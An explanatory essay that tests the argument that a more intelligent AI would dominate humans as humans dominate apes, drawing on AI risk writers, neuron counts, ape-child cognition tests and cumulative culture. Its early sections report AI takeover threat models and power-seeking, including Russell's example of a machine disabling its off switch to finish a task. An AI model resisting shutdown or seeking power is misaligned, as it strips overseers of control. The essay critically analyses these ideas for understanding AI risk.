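# What converts intelligence into control over the world

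## What do intelligence and power mean here, and why compare humans with apes?

Humans have more control over what happens on Earth than any other species. Whether chimpanzees and gorillas survive, for instance, depends mostly on what people decide about forests, hunting and conservation. A common explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued from this that a mind more intelligent than humans would decide what happens to humans, just as humans decide what happens to chimpanzees.

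Few people would dispute the two premises, but the step from them to the conclusion is hard to justify because humans differ from chimpanzees in more than intelligence. Humans have different hands, pass on skills and knowledge, number in the billions, and act together through firms, armies and states. They also had very little control over the world for most of their history. So it matters which of these factors turned intelligence into control, and which of them an AI system has or could get.

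### Who makes the argument

An early statement is *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders. Yudkowsky imagines someone watching life on Earth five million years ago. To this observer, the animals with teeth, shells and venom look dangerous. The ancestors of humans have soft fingers and no way of making steel, and the idea that they might one day edit DNA seems absurd. Yet their descendants walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky is responding to people who ask how an AI could do anything without a robot body, or where it would get money. He answers that humans invented guns and money rather than finding them in the forest.

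The Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, says that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. It argues that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this worry its usual name, the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. Russell assumes readers agree that human control over other species comes from intelligence,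 and doesn't argue for it.

People still reason this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, sorts speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. In one chain, four speakers argue that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans could not control it or negotiate with it.

Joseph Carlsmith gives a more guarded version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he points out, but they never controlled the fate of mice. A lone human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology. Chimpanzees also did nothing to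 steer human evolution, whereas humans can shape the AI systems they build.

Carlsmith still thinks that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire, partly because such agents could also form groups and make technology. But the mice are a real difficulty. One could reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, which humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. That may be right, but it changes the argument, because one then has to explain what happens at the threshold and why going further should bring a second jump of the same kind.

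### Intelligence, power and control

*Intelligence* here means the ability to learn, reason and solve new problems. It does not include what an agent already knows or what it is in a position to do.

*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes one aims at, including against the resistance of others. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz 2026) notes that cyanobacteria put oxygen into the Earth's atmosphere. All animals depend on that oxygen, but this huge effect does not count as power because no bacterium was trying to produce it. People did mean to build Tokyo, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of human control over the environment.

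*Control* is the set of actions an agent can carry out, given its body, tools, access and permissions. The phrase "control over the world" is looser and means power on a large scale. How well an agent does at a task depends on its intelligence, knowledge and control. *Power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep power because it helps with other goals.

Many AI researchers use a broader notion of intelligence than this one. Russell considers a human or machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Klotz cites a similar definition from Legg and Hutter, the capacity to achieve goals across diverse environments. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Since intelligence and power are both defined here as the ability to achieve objectives, the claim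 that more intelligence brings more power is very nearly true by definition.

If intelligence just means success at achieving goals, then the most intelligent agent has the most power by definition. Suppose the police lock up a brilliant engineer. Yesterday she could design a bridge, hire a crew and get the bridge built, and today she can't. Under this definition, she became less intelligent overnight and will become more intelligent again when a judge releases her. Her dull cousin becomes more intelligent by inheriting a construction company. No counterexample is possible, because anyone without power doesn't count as intelligent, so we learn nothing about what a machine that reasons very well would be able to do.

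One can repair the definition by comparing only agents in the same situation, with the same body, tools and permissions, and calling the one that achieves more the more intelligent. This is sensible, and it's probably what most people who use the definition mean. But it no longer fits the comparison with apes, because humans and chimpanzees have different bodies and tools. It also leaves open how far a more intelligent agent could improve its own situation, and the argument depends on the answer.

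Carlsmith avoids the problem by defining "more intelligent" as better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he expressly rules out a broader sense such as "achieving objectives". Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014) is similarly narrow. He describes general intelligence as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. On either definition, the engineer is as intelligent in her cell as she was outside it, though she has less control.

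The narrow definition makes the argument specific enough to be wrong. The argument's defenders have to show how better reasoning gets an agent the means to act and gets it past people who want to stop it. The engineer may be able to talk a guard into opening the door, but not if the guard has no key, however clever she is.

Klotz sees another circular argument in the usual praise of human intelligence. People measure a species' success by its technology and control of the environment, which intelligence produces, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. Klotz would rather measure success by how long a lineage lasts. By that standard horseshoe crabs, at over 450 million years, are far ahead of *Homo sapiens*, at roughly 300,000. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence is the best adaptation. It is less damaging to the gorilla argument, which is about control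 rather than survival, because horseshoe crabs have lasted this long without any control over whether they survive.

### Wanting power and being able to get it

The standard argument that an AI system would seek power is that some means, such as money and computing power, help with almost any goal, so the system needs nothing like ambition to pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In Russell's example, a machine with the objective of fetching coffee can't fetch it if someone has switched the machine off, so if it is intelligent enough, it has a reason to disable the switch. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) formalizes the idea with an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and always picks the strategy with the highest expected utility (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). To represent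 ignorance of what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its values at random, so that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values shuffled. A goal is convergent, roughly, if such an agent will more likely than not pursue it. Power meets this definition, to different degrees depending on how power is defined. But Tarsney also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. For example, whether a shipyard gives an agent more power than a chemistry laboratory depends on what the agent wants to make. In such cases, the theory predicts nothing until one knows the agent's goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

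Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, and separates three claims that other writers do not distinguish. The first is that power is useful for many goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue it. The third, which is much stronger, is that many agents would pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad concludes that neither the leading informal argument nor the existing theorems establish it. He also asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with good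 reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a task. Thorstad's criticism of the arguments is sound without that evidence, but it does not show that AI systems won't seek power on that scale.

Whether an AI system wants power and whether it can get power are separate questions. Carlsmith treats them as separate steps. In one step, some systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, and in the next, their power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Someone could accept the first step and reject the second because they think people would contain these systems. A system could also gain a lot of power without ever seeking it, because people kept handing it over.

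Carlsmith fills part of the gap by defining the systems that worry him as ones that outperform the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy and persuasion. That's reasonable enough, but the definition depends heavily on the conditions of today's world. A good scientist has influence today because there are laboratories to run her experiments and companies to make what she discovers, and with the same intelligence she would have had much less influence in the Stone Age.

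If Tarsney is right, power-seeking is easiest to predict in agents that have a real chance of near-total power, so we need some idea of what an agent could get before we can say much about what it will try to get. The comparison with apes bears on what an agent could get, which is the question from here on.

### Why apes?

Apes are the natural comparison because they are so close to humans. Bostrom describes the rise of *Homo sapiens* from the last common ancestor with the great apes as swift, and says it required upright posture, opposable thumbs and, crucially, "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization". If a minor change in brains led to an enormous change in power, a further step up in intelligence, this time in machines, might have a similar effect. The human rise is also the only known case of one kind of mind coming to dominate all the others. This makes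 it valuable evidence but hard to interpret, because anything that changed along with the brain could be the cause.

Bostrom's own account already includes several such causes. Better brains let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations, which gave them better technology. Farming then made populations larger and denser, so there were more ideas, they spread more easily, and some people could specialise. In this account, intelligence comes first and the rest follows from it. MIRI's essay likewise treats guns and money as products of intelligence.

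The central disagreement is whether enough intelligence produces tools, traditions and large populations by itself. If it does, an AI system that starts without them can make its own. If they are separate ingredients that humans happened to have or took a very long time to build up, a system could be extremely clever and still be weak.

The timing of human development counts against the simplest view, that intelligence alone is enough to give a species control over the world. By Klotz's figures, perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive around 70,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* had already existed for more than 200,000 years. Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in the age of hunter-gatherers, 909 years in the age of farming and 6.3 years in the industrial age. These are rough reconstructions, but they imply that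 the economy doubled about 144 times faster in the industrial age than in the farming age, and human brains did not improve by anything like that much between the first farms and the first factories. Intelligence still matters, since chimpanzees never took up farming, but a species can have human intelligence for a very long time without gaining much control over the world.

A defender of the argument can answer that machines might make the same progress much faster. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second. This speed is a large advantage if the long delay came mostly from people being slow to think of things, but a smaller one if they were waiting for experiments, harvests and more people.

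There are four main candidates for what else humans needed. The first is cumulative culture, meaning skills and knowledge that people learn from one another and improve by building on them over generations. The second is a good manipulator, a body part or device, such as the human hand, that an agent can use to grasp, move and shape things. The third is a large, well-connected population, which may come up with more inventions and lose fewer of them. The fourth is institutions, lasting sets of rules and roles, such as a firm, a court or a state, that let many people act together and let one person direct the work of thousands.

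## Does cleverness bring power among other animals?

If intelligence gives a species control over the world, then among other animals, cleverer species should have more control than duller ones, and none should be about as intelligent as humans yet nearly powerless. Whales and elephants look like possible exceptions, because some have much bigger brains than people do.

### Counting neurons

No intelligence test works equally well on a whale and an ape, so biologists look for a feature of the brain to use instead. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, so brain mass is a poor choice if elephants aren't cleverer than people. Another candidate, the encephalization quotient, divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass typical for its body size. Humans score highest, at 7 or 8. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues,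 2014) points out that the African elephant scores only 1.3, about the same as a squirrel, and that capuchin monkeys outscore great apes even though great apes behave more flexibly.

Biologists prefer to count neurons, the cells that process information, especially those in the cerebral cortex. They think this folded outer part of the brain is involved in higher cognition. Among primates and birds, species with more neurons there (or in the matching part of a bird's brain) tend to be cleverer.

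The elephant in the study had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion. But 251 billion of these were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where they may process signals from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans.

This measure deserves some suspicion. The same group had earlier proposed counting the cortex and cerebellum together, which gives elephants three times the human total. There are decent reasons to leave the cerebellum out, but the researchers set out to explain why human brains are superior, so it's not surprising that they settled on a measure that puts humans first.

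Researchers disagree about how many cortical neurons whales have. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated 37.2 billion in the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin. They call this almost twice the human number, using a human count made with their own method, but it is 2.3 times the usual human figure. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, counted 3.2 billion in a minke whale, whereas Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007) had reported 12.8 billion for the species.

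The high whale counts come from stereology. Researchers slice the cortex, place small counting frames at random positions on some of the slices, count the neurons inside the frames, and multiply the resulting density by the volume of the cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used a newer method, the isotropic fractionator. They ground the tissue in detergent to get a suspension of loose cell nuclei, dyed all the nuclei, and tagged those of neurons with an antibody. They counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope and scaled up. It didn't matter which drops they counted, because they had shaken the suspension until the nuclei were evenly spread.

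| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons, stereology | Cortical neurons, isotropic fractionator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 1,460 g | about 20 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Pilot whale | about 3,600 g | 37.2 billion | about 3 billion (predicted) |
| Baboon | 152 g | | 2.9 billion |

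Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the older whale counts are too high because the samples were too small. The 2007 minke study used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which they calculate is less than one neuron per counting frame. Mortensen's team counted an average of 198 neurons per pilot whale, so each neuron counted represents nearly 190 million in the estimate. Neurons were almost four times as dense in some parts of the minke's cortex as in others, and a sparse sample can easily misrepresent that variation.

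Small random samples, however, normally make some estimates too high and others too low. The estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion, while the newer method predicts about 3 billion. If those ten estimates are wrong, they are all too high, which small samples alone wouldn't cause.

A better argument for the low count is that it fits what biologists know about other animals. Based on other non-primate mammals, a cortex the size of the minke's should hold 3.4 billion neurons, which is very close to the low count. The 2007 figure would require nearly five times the neuron density that the 2025 team measured in the grey matter. The two methods have also given matching results when researchers compared them using adequate stereological samples. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, treats the fractionator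 as validated.

The 2025 team adds that the two minke studies roughly agree on the number of cells that aren't neurons. This is weaker support than it looks, because the fractionator method counts any nucleus that the antibody misses as a non-neuron. The 9.6 billion disputed neurons would be only 7% of the 133 billion other cells in the minke's cortex, so the studies could still roughly agree even if one had counted those neurons as other cells. The team kept the other half of the brain, so in principle someone could count the cells of the same animal both ways.

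The whale figures come from doubling the counts for the right half of one brain, that of an adult male minke from an Icelandic whaling season. The elephant figures also come from a single adult male. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect individuals to differ by 20 to 50%, which wouldn't close a fourfold gap. Generalizing from one minke to all whales and dolphins is a much bigger step, and they do so only as a working hypothesis. The human neuron count is also disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone really knows it, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it against criticism of the sample size and the method.

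The low count is probably right for the minke, but the count for dolphins is still uncertain. Either way, neuron counts give no good reason to think that any animal rivals humans in intelligence. If the low counts hold, great apes come second to humans, with 6 to 9 billion cortical neurons, and whales fall between monkeys and apes. If pilot whales really have 37 billion, the natural conclusion is the one Mortensen and colleagues drew, that the number of cortical neurons doesn't explain why humans are cognitively superior. That is more plausible than pilot whales being cleverer than people.

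### Children and apes on the same tests

Behaviour is more direct evidence. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia, which took each of them three to five hours. The physical tasks tested how they dealt with space, quantities and causes. For example, they had to track a hidden reward as it moved, choose the larger of two amounts, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to learn from a demonstration, use and understand gestures, and work out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

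Herrmann and colleagues chose children too young for schooling to have made much difference. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on every task. The researchers expected a lead only on the social tasks, because they think humans evolved special skills for learning from the group they grow up in.

| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
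| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children led on all three social scales, not only in social learning, as Eli Elster writes in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* The two groups tied on the physical tasks overall but differed widely on some of them. With the stick, 74% of chimpanzees succeeded and only 23% of children. The children did better when they had to judge a cause before acting, for example by working out from a noise where the reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's minds as a special case.

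The very large gap in social learning comes from just three trials per subject. Without that scale, the children's average lead on the social scales falls from 38 percentage points to a still clear 20.

In a letter titled *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, the primatologists de Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008) objected to the design because the children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone and confined and had to learn from a human. Apes do learn from other apes, in the wild and in experiments.

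Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences should have hurt the apes on the physical tasks as well. They had also tested how subjects reacted to unfamiliar people and objects, and found that the children were shyer than the apes. The one study they knew of that compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. But they acknowledged that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children tend to copy the exact method. So the 10% score partly measures how willing chimpanzees are to copy a person, not only how well they can do it.

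The difference in upbringing is harder to dismiss. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them things, and Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that most apes in such studies had not. They describe an earlier experiment on pointing in which the two apes raised by humans did about as well as the children, though averaging the scores of all the apes made this hard to see. The children and apes in the Herrmann study also didn't overlap in age, since the apes were between 3 and 21.

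Boesch had argued more broadly, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), that captive apes and middle-class Western children don't represent their species. Tomasello and Call (2008) replied that they knew of no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, that they have more. This somewhat supports Leavens, because it suggests that upbringing changes what an ape can do.

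So the experiment is weak evidence about which social skills are inborn. The tie between toddlers and chimpanzees with an average age of ten suggests that humans don't start out far ahead in dealing with physical objects. It doesn't show that apes rival humans in intelligence, because the chimpanzees were much older than the children. Human adults would surely do far better, but testing them wouldn't isolate raw intelligence, because they have also had decades of language and other people's ideas.

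The same tests also fail to separate other animals as neuron counts would suggest. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes, although chimpanzees have more than twice as many cortical neurons as baboons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to a bird. The tasks may be too easy to reveal differences, or extra neurons may matter less than advocates of neuron counts think. Either way, we can rank animals by cleverness only roughly.

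### Do clever animals have more control?

Even a rough ranking of species by intelligence shows that cleverness hasn't made other animals dominant. Between 170,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees live in the wild, all in equatorial Africa. Rhesus monkeys have about a quarter as many cortical neurons, but they live from Afghanistan to the Chinese coast, a wider range than any other primate except humans. There are around 400,000 African elephants and at least 600,000 bottlenose dolphins, while crabeater seals, which aren't especially known for intelligence, number in the millions. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools but live on only a few Pacific islands, while house sparrows, which don't make tools, number more than a billion. Ravens, however, are clever and live across most of the Northern Hemisphere.

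These numbers are a crude guide. Humans have killed many apes and elephants, and have made life easier for sparrows. Small animals also tend to outnumber large ones, and a species can be numerous without controlling anything. Animals' effects on their surroundings are a better guide. Elephants can turn woodland into grassland, but they do it by using their weight to push over trees. Beavers, which are rodents, flood valleys by building dams. The longest known beaver dam is more than 700 metres long, and no ape builds anything comparable.

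*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post, uses this kind of comparison against the gorilla argument. Humans and chimpanzees are only one case, so the post looks for others in which animals of different intelligence live side by side. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which fairly often kill them. The writer knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less intelligent ones, wipe out the ones that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem. The post concludes that something qualitative separates humans from all other animals, and that a similar divide might or might not exist between humans and future AI.

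The writer admits to being underinformed, and leopards are only one example, but the example is the right kind of test, and the figures above support the same conclusion. They count against the idea that a modest lead in intelligence is enough to control everyone else, though they can't rule out a weak advantage from cleverness, because body size, diet and habitat vary so much between species.

One commenter uses the game of Chicken to explain why the smarter side might not win a direct contest. Two drivers head towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel beats one who can still think it over, because the second driver's best response is to swerve. Intelligence could still help, since a clever driver might think of throwing away the wheel first. Biologists use the same game to explain why a stag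 will often yield to a rival without a fight.

### Does intelligence matter only above a threshold?

Several people who replied to the post think there is a threshold of intelligence below which teeth, size and fast breeding matter more than brains, so they wouldn't expect cleverer animals below it to be in charge. They disagree about what changes at the threshold. One suggests weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and thinks a bow and arrow would be enough. Another suggests shelter and stored food. The most popular answer is cumulative culture.

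The threshold reply would fit almost any animal evidence, including the evidence we have, because it predicts no clear pattern below the threshold and humans are the only case above it. Anyone who relies on it can't also use other animals as evidence that more intelligence generally means more power, and still needs a reason to expect a second threshold above the human one.

One commenter thinks a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, so an AI could differ from humans only in how fast it does so. In a separate exchange, another commenter suggests that computing speed, added to an AI's other advantages, could make the gap between AI and humans large enough. The commenter imagines waking up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and says the developments would be overwhelming after a few such days. That seems right, since falling thirty days behind for each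 day of one's own work is a large handicap, even if other people are no cleverer. But the commenter adds that the analogy holds only if the world is full of fast AIs.

The threshold may also not be one of intelligence at all. In the Herrmann experiment, chimpanzees kept up with the children on physical problems and fell furthest behind when they had to copy a solution. If that gap is real, and if copying is what lets knowledge build up, the members of a species could become much better at solving problems alone and still never cross the threshold.

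## How does culture that builds on itself produce power?

A discovery that nobody copies is lost when its discoverer dies. If others copy it, they can start where the discoverer stopped. Culture accumulates this way, which could explain how humans went from stone spear points to steel while their brains barely changed.

Culture builds on itself in four steps. Someone invents something, such as a better way of sharpening a spear. Other people copy it. The group retains it, so enough people still know it after the inventor dies. Then someone improves it, by luck or on purpose, and the new version spreads. The encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) compares retention to a ratchet, which lets a wheel turn forwards but not back.

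Culture that builds on itself gives people more control over the world. A hunter who learned archery from his father may be no more intelligent than an ancestor who hunted with a pointed stick, but he can kill a deer from much further away.

### Why accurate copying matters

Suppose that making a fishing net takes 20 steps and that one wrong step ruins the net. Each expert teaches three young people, who never correct the mistakes they learn. If they learn each step correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Three learners then yield 1.08 new experts on average, just enough to replace the old one. At 90% accuracy they yield only 0.36, and a village that started with a hundred net-makers would have, on average, fewer than one left after five generations.

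| Accuracy per step | Learners who get all 20 steps right | New experts per old expert | Longest skill the village can keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 0.36 | 10 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 1.08 | 21 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 2.45 | 109 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2.94 | 1,098 steps |

Raising the accuracy with which people copy each step from 90% to 99% lets the village keep skills with about ten times as many steps. Accuracy also determines whether inventions last. At 95%, a net-maker who adds five useful steps makes the skill too long to survive, however good the new net is. Real skills can survive more copying errors than this, because a net with one bad knot still catches fish and people notice mistakes. Chance also affects whether skills survive, and small, isolated populations may lose them more easily, as people in Tasmania perhaps did.

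Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, also found a threshold in a computer simulation. Each simulated group began with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 events, it gained another simple skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. The researchers varied how often each of these happened, using the rate of loss to represent inaccurate copying. Complex culture built up only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, and it increased sharply when that share fell from 50% to 40%. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in how rich the cultures became. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of inventing simple skills made no significant difference.

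Part of this result comes from how the model works. A group that loses skills more often than it gains them can't accumulate many, so a threshold near one half is almost unavoidable. Nobody in the model can invent a complex skill from scratch, so even a very intelligent individual can add little. Lewis and Laland acknowledge this, and add that there were no data on how accurately different species copy. Still, the model makes it plausible that a modest improvement in copying could have had very large effects.

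### Franklin's crew in the Arctic

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich asks how humans came to live in such different habitats with few genetic adaptations to any of them, and he doubts that intelligence explains it. One of his cases is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. According to Kay's review of the book, the ships carried fuel, enough food for years and a well-stocked library. They got stuck in the ice of the Canadian Arctic. Holmes (2016), in a magazine article with the same title as the book, says the last of the men starved three years after setting off. Most of the men were young and healthy. The Inuit had lived comfortably in the area for generations, and their name for a nearby bay, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat".

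Franklin's men had a long time to work out how to survive, and there is no reason to think they were less intelligent than the Inuit. But they did not know how to hunt seals through the ice, sew warm clothes from skins or build houses from snow.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. More than a hundred men in one place need far more game than a few families do, and disease may have weakened them. Writers who collect stories of lost explorers also tend to choose those who died. But Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters at that bay from 1903, learned from the local Inuit how to dress and travel, and did well. Intelligence was a poor substitute for generations of local know-how, at least over a few years. Everyone involved was intelligent, so the case can't show that intelligence is unimportant.

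### Can animals learn what they can't work out?

Amundsen relied on know-how copying, which means learning from another individual how to do something one could not have worked out alone. Many researchers thought only humans could do this. Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether chimpanzees and bumblebees could too.

*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) studied 66 chimpanzees living in two groups in large forested enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each group got a box of peanuts that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch one of about 75 wooden balls around the box, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring and put the ball into a hole in the drawer. When the drawer slid back, a few peanuts came out.

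No chimpanzee got the drawer to work in three months. They clearly wanted the peanuts, since both groups once broke the lid off and took them. The boxes stayed in the enclosures for another eight months, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

The researchers then trained one adult female from each group, out of sight of the others, for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. Over the next two months, each group had 39 two-hour sessions with its trained female. Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to work the box. All fourteen had watched a success from close by at least nine times. Rachel learned after watching nine successes and went on to work the box 926 times, but Maggie watched 289 and never learned.

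The 14 might each have found the solution alone, so the team tested whether the order in which they learned matched who had watched whom, and it did. At the low end of the estimates, a typical female who had watched ten successes would learn 5.6 times as fast as one who had watched none. But the estimates vary widely, and social learning might account for as few as 18.5% of the cases.

The two phases differed in set-up as well as demonstrator. In the second phase, the box was attached to the mesh of the indoor building and an experimenter supplied the peanuts by hand. No group got this set-up without a trained female. Thieves also took most of the video from the first phase, so the researchers' own account is the only evidence for hundreds of failed attempts. And the experiment can't distinguish chimpanzees that copied the actions from ones that only learned that balls go in the drawer.

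*The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers taught a chimpanzee in one group a two-step way of getting food from a box, and a chimpanzee in another group a different way. No chimpanzee had got the food without a demonstrator. Each method spread through its own group, then to a second and a third. If the animals had learned only that the box held food, the groups would have had no reason to stick to different methods.

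In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a smaller box, with sugar solution under a clear lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid and gave access to the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day without a demonstrator, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. The 24-day trial was about three times as long as the average bumblebee spends foraging in its life, which is about eight days. With an easier one-step box, 13 bees in two colonies taught themselves to open it within 12 days.

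Even training a demonstrator was difficult. Bees would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a second reward under it, which was later removed. The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for up to 13 hours. Five learned to open the box, although none had ever received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

All five bees that succeeded had a partner that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Five other bees with such partners failed, as did all five whose partners pushed the tabs separately. This split would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so it is only suggestive. But it fits Bridges and colleagues' explanation that a bee following close behind a squeezing partner makes nearly the same movement itself, so it can connect the movement with the sugar without understanding what the other bee is doing. If they are right, an animal doesn't need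 to be at all clever to learn a skill it couldn't have invented.

### Are apes limited to what they could invent?

Chimpanzees have dozens of local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue that chimpanzees mostly reinvent these skills rather than copy them. A species' zone of latent solutions is everything its members could work out individually in the right circumstances. On this view, seeing others crack nuts draws a young chimpanzee's attention to nuts and stones, and the chimpanzee then works out the technique itself. Being around others affects how common a skill is, but not its form. If apes can't learn skills outside their zone, their traditions can last for thousands of years without building on one another.

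Tennie and colleagues compare this to a modified telephone game. In the usual game, players whisper a sentence along a line until it turns into nonsense. In their version, each player only taps the next one on the shoulder, and a separate helper behind each player whispers the sentence. The players all end up with nearly the same sentence, so they appear to have copied each other even though none of them did.

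Tennie and colleagues think nut-cracking works like this, partly because archaeologists have found 4,300-year-old chimpanzee tools that fit the technique chimpanzees use today. Copying should have introduced changes over that time, if only by mistake. But they concede that the technique might have stayed the same because there is only one good way to crack a nut. Animals can also copy very accurately. Whiten and Rutz cite an estimate of over 99.9% accuracy for house finch songs over 44 years.

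Apes can probably learn things outside their zone. The 2024 experiments count against the strict version of the hypothesis, and so do the more than 20 studies collected in *Diverse species readily acquire copies of novel actions from others* (Whiten 2024), in which mammals, birds, fish and insects learned from others what none had managed alone. A supporter could reply that with more animals or more time, one would have found the solution, and Bridges and colleagues allow that one bee in a million might solve their box. But this reply is available after any experiment, so a hypothesis that relies on it predicts very little.

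Both 2024 experiments are still consistent with a weaker claim, that the traditions of wild apes consist mostly of things each ape could reinvent. Humans trained the original demonstrators, and no animal added a further step to what it had learned. Apes and bees can copy a skill they could not work out alone, but some individual has to come up with it first. So human and animal culture may differ less in copying than in the supply of things worth copying.

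### Culture that doesn't run out

Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. According to Whiten and Rutz, there is some evidence for accumulation in bighorn sheep. When people moved sheep to places where earlier populations had died out, the newcomers didn't migrate at first. Over several decades, their descendants migrated further and got better at reaching the high pastures at the best time. Humpback whale songs also grow more complex, until simpler new songs replace them.

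Morgan and Feldman think human culture is unique in being open-ended, meaning it can keep accumulating without reaching a limit. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?*, Morgan suggests that animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. His example is making his sons' breakfast, which involves fetching the pots, adding the ingredients in the right order, cooking them to the right thickness and serving them, each of which has its own steps.

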